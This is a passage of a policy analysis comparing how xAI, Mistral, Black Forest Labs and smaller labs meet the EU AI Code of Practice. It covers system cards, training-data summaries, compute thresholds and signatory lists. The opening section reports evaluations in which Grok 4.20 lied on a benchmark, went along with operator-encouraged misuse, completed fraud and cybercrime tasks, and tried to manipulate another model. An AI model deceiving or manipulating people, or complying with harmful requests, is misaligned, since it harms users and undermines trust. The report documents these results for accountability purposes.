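The *Grok 4.20 System Card*, dated 7 April 2026, is xAI's most informative document on loss of control. xAI tested the model for deception, overconfidence and agreeing too readily with users. It also ran an automated audit in which a program invented scenarios to tempt the model into bad behaviour. Some results were good. The model lied 27% of the time on the MASK benchmark, compared with 43% for Grok 4.

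xAI also published other, less flattering results. When an operator's instructions encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 went along with it in 32% of cases, twice the rate of Grok 4. It also carried out 30% of the tasks in a test covering fraud, harassment and cybercrime. xAI tested for harmful manipulation with a game in which the model tries to trick another model into saying a codeword. Grok 4.20 won 8% of the time, which xAI took as a sign of low risk, though it admitted that the test was particularly simple.

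xAI's framework at the time still required its models to answer no more than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. But xAI gave no figure for this in the card, and wrote only that its filter refuses "almost all" such direct requests.

xAI adopted the name SpaceXAI in the summer of 2026 and published two model cards under it, the *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) on 14 July and the *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) on 12 August. Both are much longer than the April card, but most of the extra pages cover programming, office work and engineering. Neither includes a test of manipulation or an audit for sabotage. On loss of control, the company reported little beyond honesty and the tendency to agree with users.

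xAI also changed the honesty test so that obvious role-play no longer counts as lying, so the lying rates of 0.67% for Grok 4.5 and 1.90% for Grok 4.6 are not comparable with the 27% for Grok 4.20. For Grok 4.5, xAI described the result as an indicator it tracks rather than a pass-or-fail test.

xAI promised in June to assess four risks. The test results it published in July and August covered two of them well, one thinly and one not at all. It may have sent the missing results privately to the AI Office in a Model Report.

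### The record on four commitments

The table compares xAI's public documents with four of the chapter's commitments.

| Commitment | What xAI's public documents show | What only the AI Office can check |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | xAI refers to tiers but has not published them | Where the tiers lie and which ones Grok has reached |
| Outside evaluation | Outsiders tested an early Grok 4.20 and an unrestricted Grok 4.6 | Who did most of the safety testing, for how long, and what they found |
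| Security | A list of attackers to withstand and some of the measures | The full Security Goal and whether the measures work |
| Incident reporting | A promise to meet the legal deadlines | Whether xAI has reported any incidents, and how quickly |

The public record on risk tiers is thin and confusing. SpaceXAI reported that Grok 4.6 scored below its framework's thresholds for dual-use knowledge, which helps both legitimate researchers and people who want to build weapons. But none of the three frameworks contains such a threshold. The 2025 limits covered refusals and honesty, and the 2026 version contains no numbers.

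On a test of practical problems in virology laboratories, scores rose from 54% for Grok 4.20 to 67.4% for Grok 4.6. In April, xAI quoted a human baseline of 22%. Without the threshold, a reader can't tell how close Grok 4.6 is to it.

xAI has let outsiders test its models, but it has not committed itself to doing so in the latest framework. For Grok 4.20, it gave evaluators an early version so that they could probe its refusals and look for deception and scheming. For Grok 4.6, it gave them a version without the usual restrictions, which is closer to what the chapter asks for, and wrote that they confirmed its own results on cyberattacks. It named neither group. The Grok 4.6 card does credit the company Scale AI with one test of refusals on radiological and nuclear topics. The Grok 4.5 card has no account of outside safety evaluators at all, although the chapter normally requires them.

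xAI's promises have grown most in security. In August 2025 it claimed only that its measures could stop "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. Its June 2026 framework adds insiders and state-sponsored attackers, which on paper exceeds the chapter's minimum. xAI also bases its controls on a published American security standard. It refers to SOC 2 evaluations, in which an outside auditor examines whether a company's controls work over a period of time, but has not published the results.

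Incident reporting has changed in a similar way. In 2025 xAI wrote that it "may" notify law enforcement of an imminent threat if it thought this was warranted. It now commits to giving the authorities a copy of any legally required incident report by the deadline. The framework doesn't state the chapter's reporting deadlines, which range from two to fifteen days.

The European rules may now affect how xAI releases its models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch of Grok 4.5 on 8 July. According to xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), the model reached the EU market on 14 July, which is also the date on its model card. A signatory must give the AI Office its Model Report by the day of EU release, so xAI may have used the six days to finish its paperwork.

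Ratings of Grok as a consumer product don't help much here, because the safety and security chapter is about large-scale harm from the underlying model. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), for example, rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable" after testing ordinary use of the mobile app, the website and the Grok account on X.

### What xAI discloses about its training data

In December 2025, Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models scored AI companies item by item on how much they disclosed. Its *xAI Transparency Report* gave xAI 0 for data acquisition because the company did not disclose whether it had crawled the web, licensed data or used data from its own products.

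Later that month, xAI published a short answer to most of these questions because of AB 2013, a Californian law that took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires developers of generative AI to disclose details of their training datasets. In a page or two at the end of its December framework, xAI named no dataset but wrote that Grok was trained on public internet data, third parties' data, users' data and data that it generated itself, amounting to "trillions to tens of trillions of tokens" (a token is a word or part of a word).

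At about the same time, xAI asked a federal court to permanently bar California's attorney general from enforcing AB 2013, the state's law on data, according to National Law Review's *The Unmaking of Grok* (2026). But xAI wrote a framework to comply with California's law on safety. This resembles its decision to sign only the safety and security chapter of the EU code.

xAI has also published the summary that the AI Act requires. Maynard, in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, identified the document of 8 July 2026 as xAI's first. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Voice* (2026) followed on 29 July. On 12 August the company updated the first document to cover Grok 4.6, in SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026).

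For nearly a year, the duty applied and xAI released Grok 4 Fast, Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20, but Maynard could find no summary for any of them. Whether xAI broke the rules depends on whether these count as new models or as versions of Grok 4, for which it has until 2027 to publish a summary.

xAI disclosed more in the updated summary than it ever had before. It selected the highest size band for text, images, audio and video, and reported using every category of source on the form: public datasets, licensed data, other private data, its own crawler, user data and synthetic data. But the size bands are not very informative, since Maynard found an open model with only three billion parameters in the same top band for text.

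Other answers are vague. SpaceXAI was asked for the most relevant domain names that the crawler visited, but it named only X and otherwise listed types of site, such as government resources and educational repositories. It was also asked which opt-out protocols it honours, and wrote that it respects instructions not to train on crawled content, without naming robots.txt or any other standard. It treats a US government list of piracy sites as "a signal" when deciding what to leave out, while the Copyright chapter has a firmer rule on such sites.

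The form also asks whether the provider has signed the code's commitments to respect opt-outs, and xAI ticked "No". Maynard took this to mean that xAI had not signed the code at all. The answer is accurate, but it concerns only the Copyright chapter, not the safety and security chapter that xAI signed.

Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin have graded dozens of these summaries from A+ to F. They used the text of the Act and the Commission's explanatory notice to judge how transparent each summary was and how useful it was to people such as rightsholders. The following grades come from AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*.

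| Model | Provider's signature | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Voice Think Fast | Safety and Security only | C+ | C |
| Grok 4.5 | Safety and Security only | C | C |
| Mistral Large 3 | All three chapters | C | C |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | All three chapters | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | All three chapters | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | None | C | D+ |

xAI's summaries are mediocre, but so are those of companies that signed everything. In AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the researchers complained that no provider had said which specific websites it crawled. They did single out xAI for failing to mention the removal of child sexual abuse material from its training data. The August update lists filters for illegal content in general but still doesn't mention it.

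A low grade does not prove a breach, because the European Commission set a modest standard. Its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) says the template is intended as a "common minimal baseline".

### The merger with SpaceX

SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought xAI in early 2026, according to GovConWire's *SpaceX Acquires xAI to Advance Space-Based Artificial Intelligence*. The combined company listed its shares in June, and xAI became SpaceXAI in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026).

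The signature most likely still applies despite these changes. In its August summary the company called itself SpacexAI LLC, formerly xAI LLC, while its model cards described SpaceXAI as a trading name of XAI LLC. These descriptions don't quite match, but both refer to the same legal entity under a new name, and it has kept its Californian address and its authorised representative in Estonia. The Commission's list still had it as xAI in September 2026. SpaceX itself has not signed. If it moved the Grok models to another subsidiary, that company would become the provider and would presumably have to sign for itself.

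The merger may also have increased the maximum fine, which rises with turnover. If the Commission counted the whole group's turnover, it would include revenue from rocket launches and satellite internet.

### Principle or convenience

One explanation for the partial signature is xAI's own, that it accepts rules on safety and objects to the rest. This deserves to be taken seriously because the chapter it signed requires by far the most work from a lab with advanced models. If xAI had simply wanted to avoid effort, it could have signed nothing, as Meta did. xAI has since adopted the four named risks, widened its security goals and published test results that make Grok look bad.

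A less generous explanation is that xAI signed the chapter closest to its existing promises and avoided the ones that concern its data. It had pledged at the Seoul summit in 2024 to publish a safety framework and had a draft by February 2025, so it had already committed to producing the chapter's central document. The Californian lawsuit and xAI's silence on data acquisition both suggest that it guards its data closely.

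This second account needs correcting, because staying out of the two chapters did little to keep xAI's data secret. The Act requires the technical documentation and the public summary whether or not a company signs, and most of what signatories enter in the Transparency chapter's form goes to the authorities in confidence. But xAI did avoid making promises about how its crawlers behave, which sites they skip, and how it answers rightsholders who complain. Those promises could be expensive for a company that crawls the web and also trains on posts from X.

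The lawsuit doesn't settle the matter, since a company that objects to disclosure rules on principle would also sue. The complaint about innovation is better evidence. It might apply to the Copyright chapter, which restricts what a lab may collect, but it is hard to apply to the Transparency chapter, which mainly requires short answers on a form. xAI has never explained how that requirement would hold back innovation.

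Convenience also explains xAI's safety record better than principle does. xAI released Grok 4 without a report weeks before promising to sign, and it made an exception to its own limit within about a week of publishing that limit. A lab that accepted safety duties for their own sake would probably have done neither. xAI has been more willing to write down procedures than to be bound by numerical limits. Still, its June 2026 framework contains commitments, in the chapter's own terms, that the August 2025 version lacked, so signing has probably had some effect on what xAI promises, whatever its motive.

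## Mistral AI: signing all three chapters

Mistral AI signed the whole code, although it had lobbied against rules for AI models in 2023 and asked the Commission to postpone them only days before it agreed to sign. Arthur Mensch, a former Google DeepMind researcher, founded the company in Paris in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who both came from Meta. Later that year it released its first open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. It has kept releasing open-weight models since, as Nolan (2026) noted in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*.

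### From lobbying to signing

In 2023 Mistral led the opposition to any regulation of foundation models, then the usual term for what the Act calls general-purpose AI models. Cédric O, a former French state secretary for digital affairs, argued on its behalf that the Act could kill the company. Rules on models affect a company like Mistral more directly than rules on products, because they bind the developer whatever its customers build. The final Act kept duties for models but exempted open-source ones from some of the documentation. This suited Mistral, though it is hard to say how much its lobbying contributed.

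In early July 2025, Mistral's chief executive joined those of more than 40 other European companies, including ASML, Philips and Siemens, in asking the Commission for a two-year "clock-stop". According to Kroet (2025), in *EU waiting for companies to sign delayed AI Code*, they wanted more time for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models, with the rules for the latter due to apply in less than a month. A pause would mainly have helped Mistral with new models, since the Act already gave those on the market until August 2027.

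The Commission published the code on 10 July, and Mistral agreed to sign almost immediately. OpenAI announced on 11 July that it would sign. MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025) described OpenAI as the second leading AI company to do so, after Mistral.

Signing was less of a reversal than it looks, because the letter was about when the duties would start and the code was about how to meet them. By 10 July, a source told Kroet, the Commission was considering a delay only for high-risk systems. Mistral would therefore have to comply in August whether or not it signed, and it had good reason to choose the method the regulator had helped prepare.

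### Which models have systemic risk

Mistral's obligations from signing depend mainly on whether any of its models exceeds the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 training operations. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*, a guide from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, lists Mistral Large 2 as exceeding it, alongside GPT-4o and Grok 4. Mistral's own page for the model's successor, *Mistral Large 3.0*, classifies it as a "General Purpose AI Model" and does not mention systemic risk.

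A rule of thumb helps to check both claims. Training takes roughly six operations for every parameter that the model uses and every token that it processes, so the total is about

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters in use and D the number of training tokens.

Large 2 dates from mid-2024 and uses all of its 123 billion parameters for every token, according to IntuitionLabs' *Mistral Large 3* (2025). It would reach the threshold after training on about 13.6 trillion tokens. Mistral has reported training a far smaller model, released in 2025, on more than 10 trillion tokens of text. This makes Hugging Face's claim plausible but doesn't confirm it.

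Heise's *Mistral 3* explained that Large 3 has 675 billion parameters but uses only 41 billion of them at a time. Mistral would have to train it on about 41 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Large 3 may therefore have taken less computation to train than Large 2, despite being more than five times the size, and Mistral's classification of it is credible.

The hardest case is Large 4, a trillion-parameter model that Mistral released in October 2026. Mistral's vice president of science, Pierre Stock, told Nolan that the company trained it on its own 10-megawatt cluster in France, "a fraction of what all the competitors use". But if each chip draws 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, 10 megawatts can still run 5,000 chips. At 10^15 operations per second each, they would reach the 10^25 threshold in about 23 days. Older chips might take twice as long, but a three-month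 training run would still pass it comfortably. Large 4 may well be the first new model for which the Safety and Security chapter binds Mistral in practice.

Mistral doesn't appear to have announced that it has notified the Commission of any model. If Large 2 is above the threshold, Mistral has until August 2027 to bring it into compliance. That delay doesn't apply to Large 4, which came out after the Commission gained the power to impose fines.

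Mistral opened a preview of Large 4 on 6 October and published the weights on 29 October. In between, three weeks of extra reinforcement learning, in which a model gets feedback on its attempts at tasks, raised Large 4's score on a test of coding agents from 28% to 41%. If Large 4 is covered, Mistral would have needed a Model Report by the time it first placed the model on the market. It would also have had to consider whether such a large gain called for updating the report before releasing the weights.

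### The exemption for open-weight models

Several of Mistral's models probably qualify for the Act's open-source exemption, which frees a provider from the two documentation duties in Article 53. Large 3 and the three smaller Ministral 3 models have the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to use, change and redistribute them, including commercially. Small 4 has the same licence, according to Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (2026). Medium 3.5 is less certain to qualify because it has a modified version of the open MIT licence, according to ConductAtlas' *Mistral Medium 3.5 model card*. If the modification restricts who may use the model, Medium 3.5 may not count as open-source under the Act.

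A lab can meet these conditions without being open about how it made the model. The European Open Source AI Index found the weights of Large 3 but no training code or information about the training data. The exemption requires neither, though Mistral must still publish a summary of its training content.

The exemption ends at systemic risk for good reason. Publishing the weights partly replaces documentation, because a company can examine and test the model before building on it. But it doesn't make a dangerous model safer. Users can retrain a downloaded copy so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, and the developer can't recall that copy.

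Mistral presents that permanence as an advantage. Stock argued that once the weights are public, "it's impossible to cut off access" the way a US export-control directive did in June 2026, when it forced Anthropic to suspend two models. This is reassuring for a bank that relies on the model, but it also means that no one can cut off a criminal group that has downloaded it.

An open-weight lab that passes the threshold therefore takes on the four duties of Article 55 and loses its exemption from the documentation duties. If Large 4 is above 10^25, Mistral has to document it as fully as OpenAI documents a closed model, whatever the licence.

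### What Mistral has published since signing

Mistral's early disclosures were poor. It released Large 3 and the Ministral 3 models on 2 December 2025, four months after the rules began to apply. A week later, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) argued that there was no meaningful public summary of the training data for these models, or for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 from OpenAI and Google, which had also signed the code. That month, Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* gave Mistral 0 for data acquisition, the same score as xAI, and quoted Mistral's help page: "We do not communicate on our training datasets."

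That had changed by the summer. Mistral now has a web page for each model with its release date and classification, and the page for Large 3 also has a downloadable documentation package. If Large 3 qualifies for the open-source exemption, this is more than the Act requires.

Mistral has also published training summaries. It last updated the one for its smallest Ministral 3 model, *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), on 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission could begin to impose fines. In it, Mistral reported more than 10 trillion tokens of text from public datasets, user data and specialised technical sources. The company named Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, but otherwise described its sources mostly in general terms.

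The researchers at Trinity College Dublin who grade these summaries gave this one a C for both transparency and usefulness. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes their method, which also scores each part of the form. The scores below come from the AI Accountability Lab's *Ministral 3 3B* (2026).

| Part of the summary | Transparency | Usefulness |
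|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 49% | 44% |
| Data from web crawling | 40% | 40% |
| User data | 73% | 50% |
| Synthetic and other data | 58% | 0% |
| Data processing | 100% | 79% |
| Whole summary | 58% | 59% |

Mistral was most transparent about how it processed the data and least transparent about what it took from the web, which is what rightsholders most need to know. It did not list the domains it had crawled and gave only a partial list of large public datasets.

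In August 2026, AIAL also reported that Mistral hadn't identified its crawlers in its summary, although the form asks for this. A publisher that doesn't know a crawler's name can't block it specifically. The omission is awkward for a signatory of the Copyright chapter, which commits companies to telling rightsholders which crawlers they use. Mistral could do this outside the summary, but publishers would then have to find the information.

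Mistral's summaries were slightly above average for usefulness among the 38 that AIAL had evaluated by August. The typical grades were C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. AIAL also gave Mistral credit for publishing a separate summary for each model in a family, whereas Google used one document for several models, but the summaries for the three Ministral 3 models are largely identical. The German company Aleph Alpha, another signatory, received an A+ for transparency for its Kolibri-1, which shows that a European developer of language models can do better.

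By December 2026, AIAL had graded five of Mistral's summaries, for Large 3, Small 4 and the three Ministral 3 models, and given each a C on both counts. It listed the summaries for two coding models, Devstral 2 and Devstral Small, as missing. Large 4 and Medium 3.5 were in neither group, so the list doesn't show whether Mistral has published summaries for them.

Outsiders can see less of Mistral's copyright policy, which the company doesn't have to publish. The policy could be complete even if they can't check it.

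Mistral does not appear to have published a Safety and Security Framework either. That would be expected if all its new models were below the threshold. If Large 4 is above it, Mistral should have sent a Framework to the AI Office, but it might not have to publish even a summary. The absence is more awkward because Mistral also pledged at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish a safety framework.

According to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight*, Large 4 refused an average of 96.6% of harmful requests about cyberattacks across three tests. The other open models in the comparison ranged from 51% to 94%. These results are useful evidence about the model as released, but they don't show what an attacker could do after retraining it to comply with such requests.

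After a Dutch privacy inquiry found chatbots giving distorted voting advice, MLex wrote that Mistral was among the companies that could be exposed to early infringements of the rules for general-purpose models. This was a warning about legal exposure, not a finding that Mistral broke the rules. The Act's duty to assess harm to society applies only to models with systemic risk, so Mistral's exposure may again depend on the systemic-risk threshold.

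### Why Mistral signed

The simplest explanation for Mistral signing all three chapters is legal certainty. The European Commission promised signatories "streamlined compliance" in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). This is worth more to Mistral than to Google, which can more easily afford to design its own approach and defend it before the regulator.

Signing also required little of Mistral in July 2025. It had two years to bring Large 2 into compliance, and it could skip most of the documentation for new models if it released them under open licences. The promises that took effect immediately were mainly about copyright. xAI did not want to make them, and Mistral's thin answers about crawling suggest that it isn't comfortable with them either.

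Customers probably influenced the decision too. Stock said that business continuity is the top request from clients in finance, manufacturing and regulated fields such as healthcare, and Mistral markets its models to governments as "Sovereign AI". These buyers have compliance departments, and a French company that rejected the EU's own code would have had to explain why to them. But OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft also signed, so signing helped Mistral avoid a disadvantage more than it set the company apart.

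Signing also gave Mistral a place in the taskforce where signatories discuss the code with the AI Office. Mistral's policy paper *European AI* also asks European policymakers for joint PhDs between universities and companies and a coordinated incentive scheme to attract talent. A good relationship with Brussels helps with such requests. However, Mistral made itself heard in 2023 without a signature, so influence was more likely an extra benefit than the main reason for signing.

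The evidence that Mistral signed out of concern for safety is weaker. Mistral trains its models to refuse harmful requests, and in August 2026 it released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that classifies content for safety. Both are worthwhile, but business customers also want them. In 2023 the company opposed binding rules for models altogether, and two years later it asked to postpone them. If Mistral had been eager to accept the safety chapter for its own sake, it would probably have published a framework by now.

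Large 4 may make Mistral's commitments under the code more demanding. If the model is above the threshold, Mistral has to bring in outside evaluators, defend its release decisions to the AI Office and report serious incidents within days, for a model it can no longer withdraw from circulation.

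## Black Forest Labs and the smaller signatories

Black Forest Labs is the only company on the list that clearly began after OpenAI's November 2023 crisis and signed the whole code. It launched in August 2024 with FLUX.1, a text-to-image model, and its team had earlier worked on the image generator Stable Diffusion. By October 2026 it had about 100 staff in Freiburg and San Francisco and had raised more than $450 million, according to Move the Needle's *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation with FLUX 3* (2026). Adobe, Canva, Meta and Microsoft build on its models.

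### The date of the signature

Black Forest Labs joined the public list between August 2025 and April 2026, probably by early February. The list grew from 27 signatories to 29 over that period, with the addition of Black Forest Labs and the French software company LINAGORA. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), from an EU policy newsletter, already put the total at 29, including xAI, on 3 February 2026. But it didn't name Black Forest Labs, and other arrivals and departures could have produced the same total.

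Black Forest Labs doesn't seem to have announced that it signed the code. Its only known statement is in the training summary for its FLUX 3 model, *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), where it ticked "Yes" on the question about signing the code. By contrast, Aleph Alpha, another German signatory, explained its reasons in a blog post, *A Signature and a Stance*.

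The summary also lists Black Forest Labs Inc. of San Francisco as the provider of FLUX 3, and the Freiburg company, BFL GmbH, as its authorised representative in the EU. The Commission's list doesn't specify which of the two signed.

### When an image model counts as general-purpose

In its guidelines, the European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission reasons that such output is flexible enough for many purposes, so a model that only makes pictures can meet the Act's requirement to perform a wide range of tasks. The same image model could design packaging, illustrate a textbook and retouch a holiday photo.

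The threshold of 10^23 operations is a hundredth of the one for systemic risk. A thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations per second, would reach it in about 28 hours. The Commission originally proposed 10^22, according to *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the final guidelines with an earlier working paper. An image model trained with 5 × 10^22 operations would have met the draft criterion but doesn't meet the final one.

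A model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP may fall outside the definition if it is too narrow, such as one that can only draw company logos, and an unusually versatile model below that threshold may fall within it. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so an image company could still dispute the Commission's reading.

Black Forest Labs seems to accept the general-purpose classification, since it filled in the Act's form for such models. The case for calling FLUX 3 general-purpose is also stronger than for a pure image generator, because it produces video and predicts actions, which can help control robots.

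It is harder to tell whether FLUX 3 is near the threshold for systemic risk. Black Forest Labs reported training it on more than a billion images and more than a million hours of video, but did not say how much computation it used. The company could certainly afford to pass 10^25 operations, which would take about 2.8 million hours on a chip of the kind described above, or around $8 million at a rental price of $3 an hour.

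If FLUX 3 did pass the threshold, Black Forest Labs would have to notify the Commission within two weeks. The company could argue in the notification that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, or poses no systemic risk for some other reason. It would have a reasonable case on three of the four risks named in the code if the model can't write software, explain how to make a weapon or act on its own. The fourth, harmful manipulation, would be harder to dismiss because fake video is an obvious tool for it.

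### What a full signature requires of an image company

If FLUX 3 was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, Black Forest Labs has to follow only the Transparency and Copyright chapters for it. The open-source exemption probably doesn't reduce the documentation much, because the Commission exempts only models whose licence lets anyone use, change and share them without payment. Black Forest Labs publishes the weights of some models, but it has separate terms for non-commercial and commercial use. Models under such terms need full documentation, including the part for customers such as Adobe that build on them.

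Many of the detailed rules in the Copyright chapter are about crawlers, and Black Forest Labs reported that neither it nor anyone acting for it used crawlers to train FLUX 3. It got the data from public datasets, licensing deals, private suppliers, users who hadn't opted out, and its own earlier models. The rules on paywalls and robots.txt therefore don't apply to how it collected this data. The company still needs a copyright policy, safeguards against output that copies protected works, and a contact for complaints.

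Rightsholders learn little from Black Forest Labs' answers. On opt-outs, the company wrote only that its data suppliers "implement a variety of measures to comply with applicable laws". A photographer who has reserved their rights can't tell whether anyone respected them. Black Forest Labs signed the Copyright chapter and xAI declined to, but both disclose that they use a US government list of piracy sites as "a signal" when excluding data. Black Forest Labs isn't necessarily in breach, since the chapter's firmer rule covers only a lab's own crawling.

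The researchers at Trinity College Dublin gave the summary a B for transparency and a C for usefulness. The B is better than any grade they have given Mistral or xAI. According to the AI Accountability Lab's *FLUX.3* (2026), the weakest parts included the description of private data, which scored 36% for completeness, and the section on data processing, which scored 22% for usefulness.

Black Forest Labs also seems to have been late with its summary, which providers are supposed to complete before release. It put FLUX 3 on the EU market on 16 July 2026, but version 1.0 of the summary is dated 1 August, one day before the Commission could begin to impose fines. In December, AIAL still could not find summaries for four FLUX.2 models that it believes need them.

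The form nevertheless led the company to disclose more than it had before. In June, Black Forest Labs' *Training Data Disclosure* (2026) had covered the whole FLUX family in a few short paragraphs to comply with California's law on training data. Signing the Code doesn't explain the improvement, because the Act requires the summary from non-signatories too.

Bria, another image company that signed all three chapters, is a better example of what signing can involve. In *EU AI Act* (2025), a notice dated 1 September, Bria published its copyright policy, a training summary and the completed Model Documentation Form, though it could have shared the form only with the authorities and its customers. It trains only on licensed data and does not crawl the web. It also described filters that stop its models from reproducing protected images, and gave an email address for complaints. It did not mention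 a Safety and Security Framework or outside evaluators, which it would normally need only for a model with systemic risk. In an opening letter to customers, it presented the signature as a reason to trust its products.

Black Forest Labs may have had a similar reason to sign, since large software companies that build its models into their products will want to know that it takes the EU's rules seriously.

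### Deepfakes

Signing the full code does little to address sexual deepfakes, the best-known harm from image models, if a model is trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Robin Rombach, the chief executive of Black Forest Labs, told G7 leaders in June 2026 that people can misuse or modify open models to make "deeply harmful content", and that these models can be difficult to withdraw. Rombach also claimed that the company's latest open models had over ten times fewer vulnerabilities of this kind than big technology companies' models. In the speech, printed in Black Forest Labs' *Our co-founder and CEO urges G7 leaders to back open innovation* (2026), Rombach supported "targeted regulation" but didn't mention the code.

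Black Forest Labs' safeguards don't come from the code either. The company last revised its *Responsible AI Development Policy* (2025) in April 2025, three months before the Commission published the code. The policy describes filtering training data with the help of the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that combats child sexual abuse material online. It also covers testing models for unsafe output and moderating use of the company's own service.

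Black Forest Labs also signed the separate code on AI-generated content, which had about 190 signatories by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission. That code addresses the problem more directly, but labelling an image as artificial doesn't prevent anyone from making it.

### Pleias and the other small signatories

Pleias, a French company, develops small language models. Its models Baguettotron and Monad received an A+ for both transparency and usefulness, the best grades of any provider that the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) has assessed. The ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* reports that only four providers had published training summaries before the Commission could impose fines, and that all four had small or open-source models.

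Signing the code is unlikely to explain these results. The Swiss AI Initiative isn't on the list of signatories, but its Apertus model received an A and an A+, while OpenAI and Anthropic signed all three chapters and received much lower grades. A developer that trains on open data risks less by describing that data.

Small models are also far below the threshold for systemic risk. By the rule of thumb applied above to Mistral's models, a language model with one billion parameters would have to train on nearly 1,700 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 floating-point operations. For comparison, the top size band on the EU's form for training summaries starts at 10 trillion tokens.

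Much less is known about Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. AIAL has found 80 training summaries and lists another 46 models whose summaries it believes are missing, but none of the models is theirs. AIAL may have overlooked their models, or the companies may have none that count as general-purpose. Nothing suggests that any of the three has trained a model with close to 10^25 floating-point operations.

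A company can also have an AI product without being the provider of a model. The Commission's guidelines treat a company that adapts someone else's model as a provider only if the adaptation takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the original took 9 × 10^23 operations, for example, a start-up would have to use more than 3 × 10^23 to adapt it.

### The eight companies that left the list

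The table compares four copies of the Commission's list. The totals exclude xAI.

| Date of copy | Signatories | Changes since the previous copy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 August 2025 | 26 | |
| 17 April 2026 | 28 | Black Forest Labs and LINAGORA joined; re-inventa replaced Re-AuditIA |
| 1 August 2026 | 21 | AI Studio Delta joined; eight companies left |
| 9 September 2026 | 21 | None |

The eight were Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. The European Commission doesn't say why they disappeared from the list, and there doesn't appear to be a public explanation elsewhere. They may have withdrawn, which signatories can do at any time. The Commission may have removed them because they don't provide a general-purpose model and have no plans to. Some could still be signatories, because the Commission lists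 only those that agree to be named.

AIAL's records contain no model from any of the eight companies that disappeared from the list, but they contain models from 17 of the 21 companies that were on it in September. The exceptions are AI Studio Delta, Dweve, Open Hippo and LINAGORA, at least under their own names. Since eight companies without a known model disappeared within 15 weeks, it seems more likely that the Commission removed them than that each company separately changed its mind. But if the Commission was removing companies without models, it is odd that Dweve and Open Hippo stayed and AI Studio Delta joined.

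Fear of fines is a weaker explanation for the withdrawals, although the companies left shortly before the Commission's enforcement powers began. Withdrawing does not change the legal duties of a company that provides a model, and a company without a model has no such duties to breach.

### Why the number of signatures is a poor measure

Between April and August 2026, the number of companies on the main list fell by a quarter, but none of those that left is known to provide a general-purpose model. In February, *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* described the 29 signatories as representing most providers of the most advanced models. They did so because they included a few companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the later departures didn't change that.

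A company with few duties under the code gives up little by signing. If it has no model, it can tell customers it has signed, has almost nothing to carry out, and can withdraw before it has one. Black Forest Labs has taken on more, but mainly paperwork that the Act largely requires anyway and copyright rules that have little to do with how it says it gets its data. It might have signed out of conviction or to reassure customers, and its conduct so far fits either explanation.

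The uncertainty over how many newer labs have signed therefore matters less than it seems. Even if all four small candidates turned out to be newer labs, the higher total would represent hardly any more safety work.

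## Newer labs that have not signed

Five well-known newer labs are missing from the latest version of the European Commission's list, dated 9 September 2026: Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab, Reflection AI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Meta, a much older company that publicly refused to sign, is also missing. The Commission names only signatories that agree to be named, so absence from the list isn't conclusive proof that a company hasn't signed.

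The table also covers the separate code on AI-generated content, which had 266 signatories when the European Commission last updated the list on 18 November 2026.

| Company | Founded | General-purpose models | Signed the code on AI-generated content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | None released by late November 2026 | Not listed |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 2025 | Inkling, from July 2026 | Not listed |
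| Reflection AI | 2024 | Beam 1.0, from October 2026 | Not listed |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | V3, V4 and others | Not listed |
| Moonshot AI | 2023 | Kimi K2.5 and others | Not listed |
| Meta | 2004 | Muse Spark and others | Yes |

### Safe Superintelligence has no model to regulate

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, took part in the attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. In June 2024 he founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. SSI describes itself on its website as having "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence".

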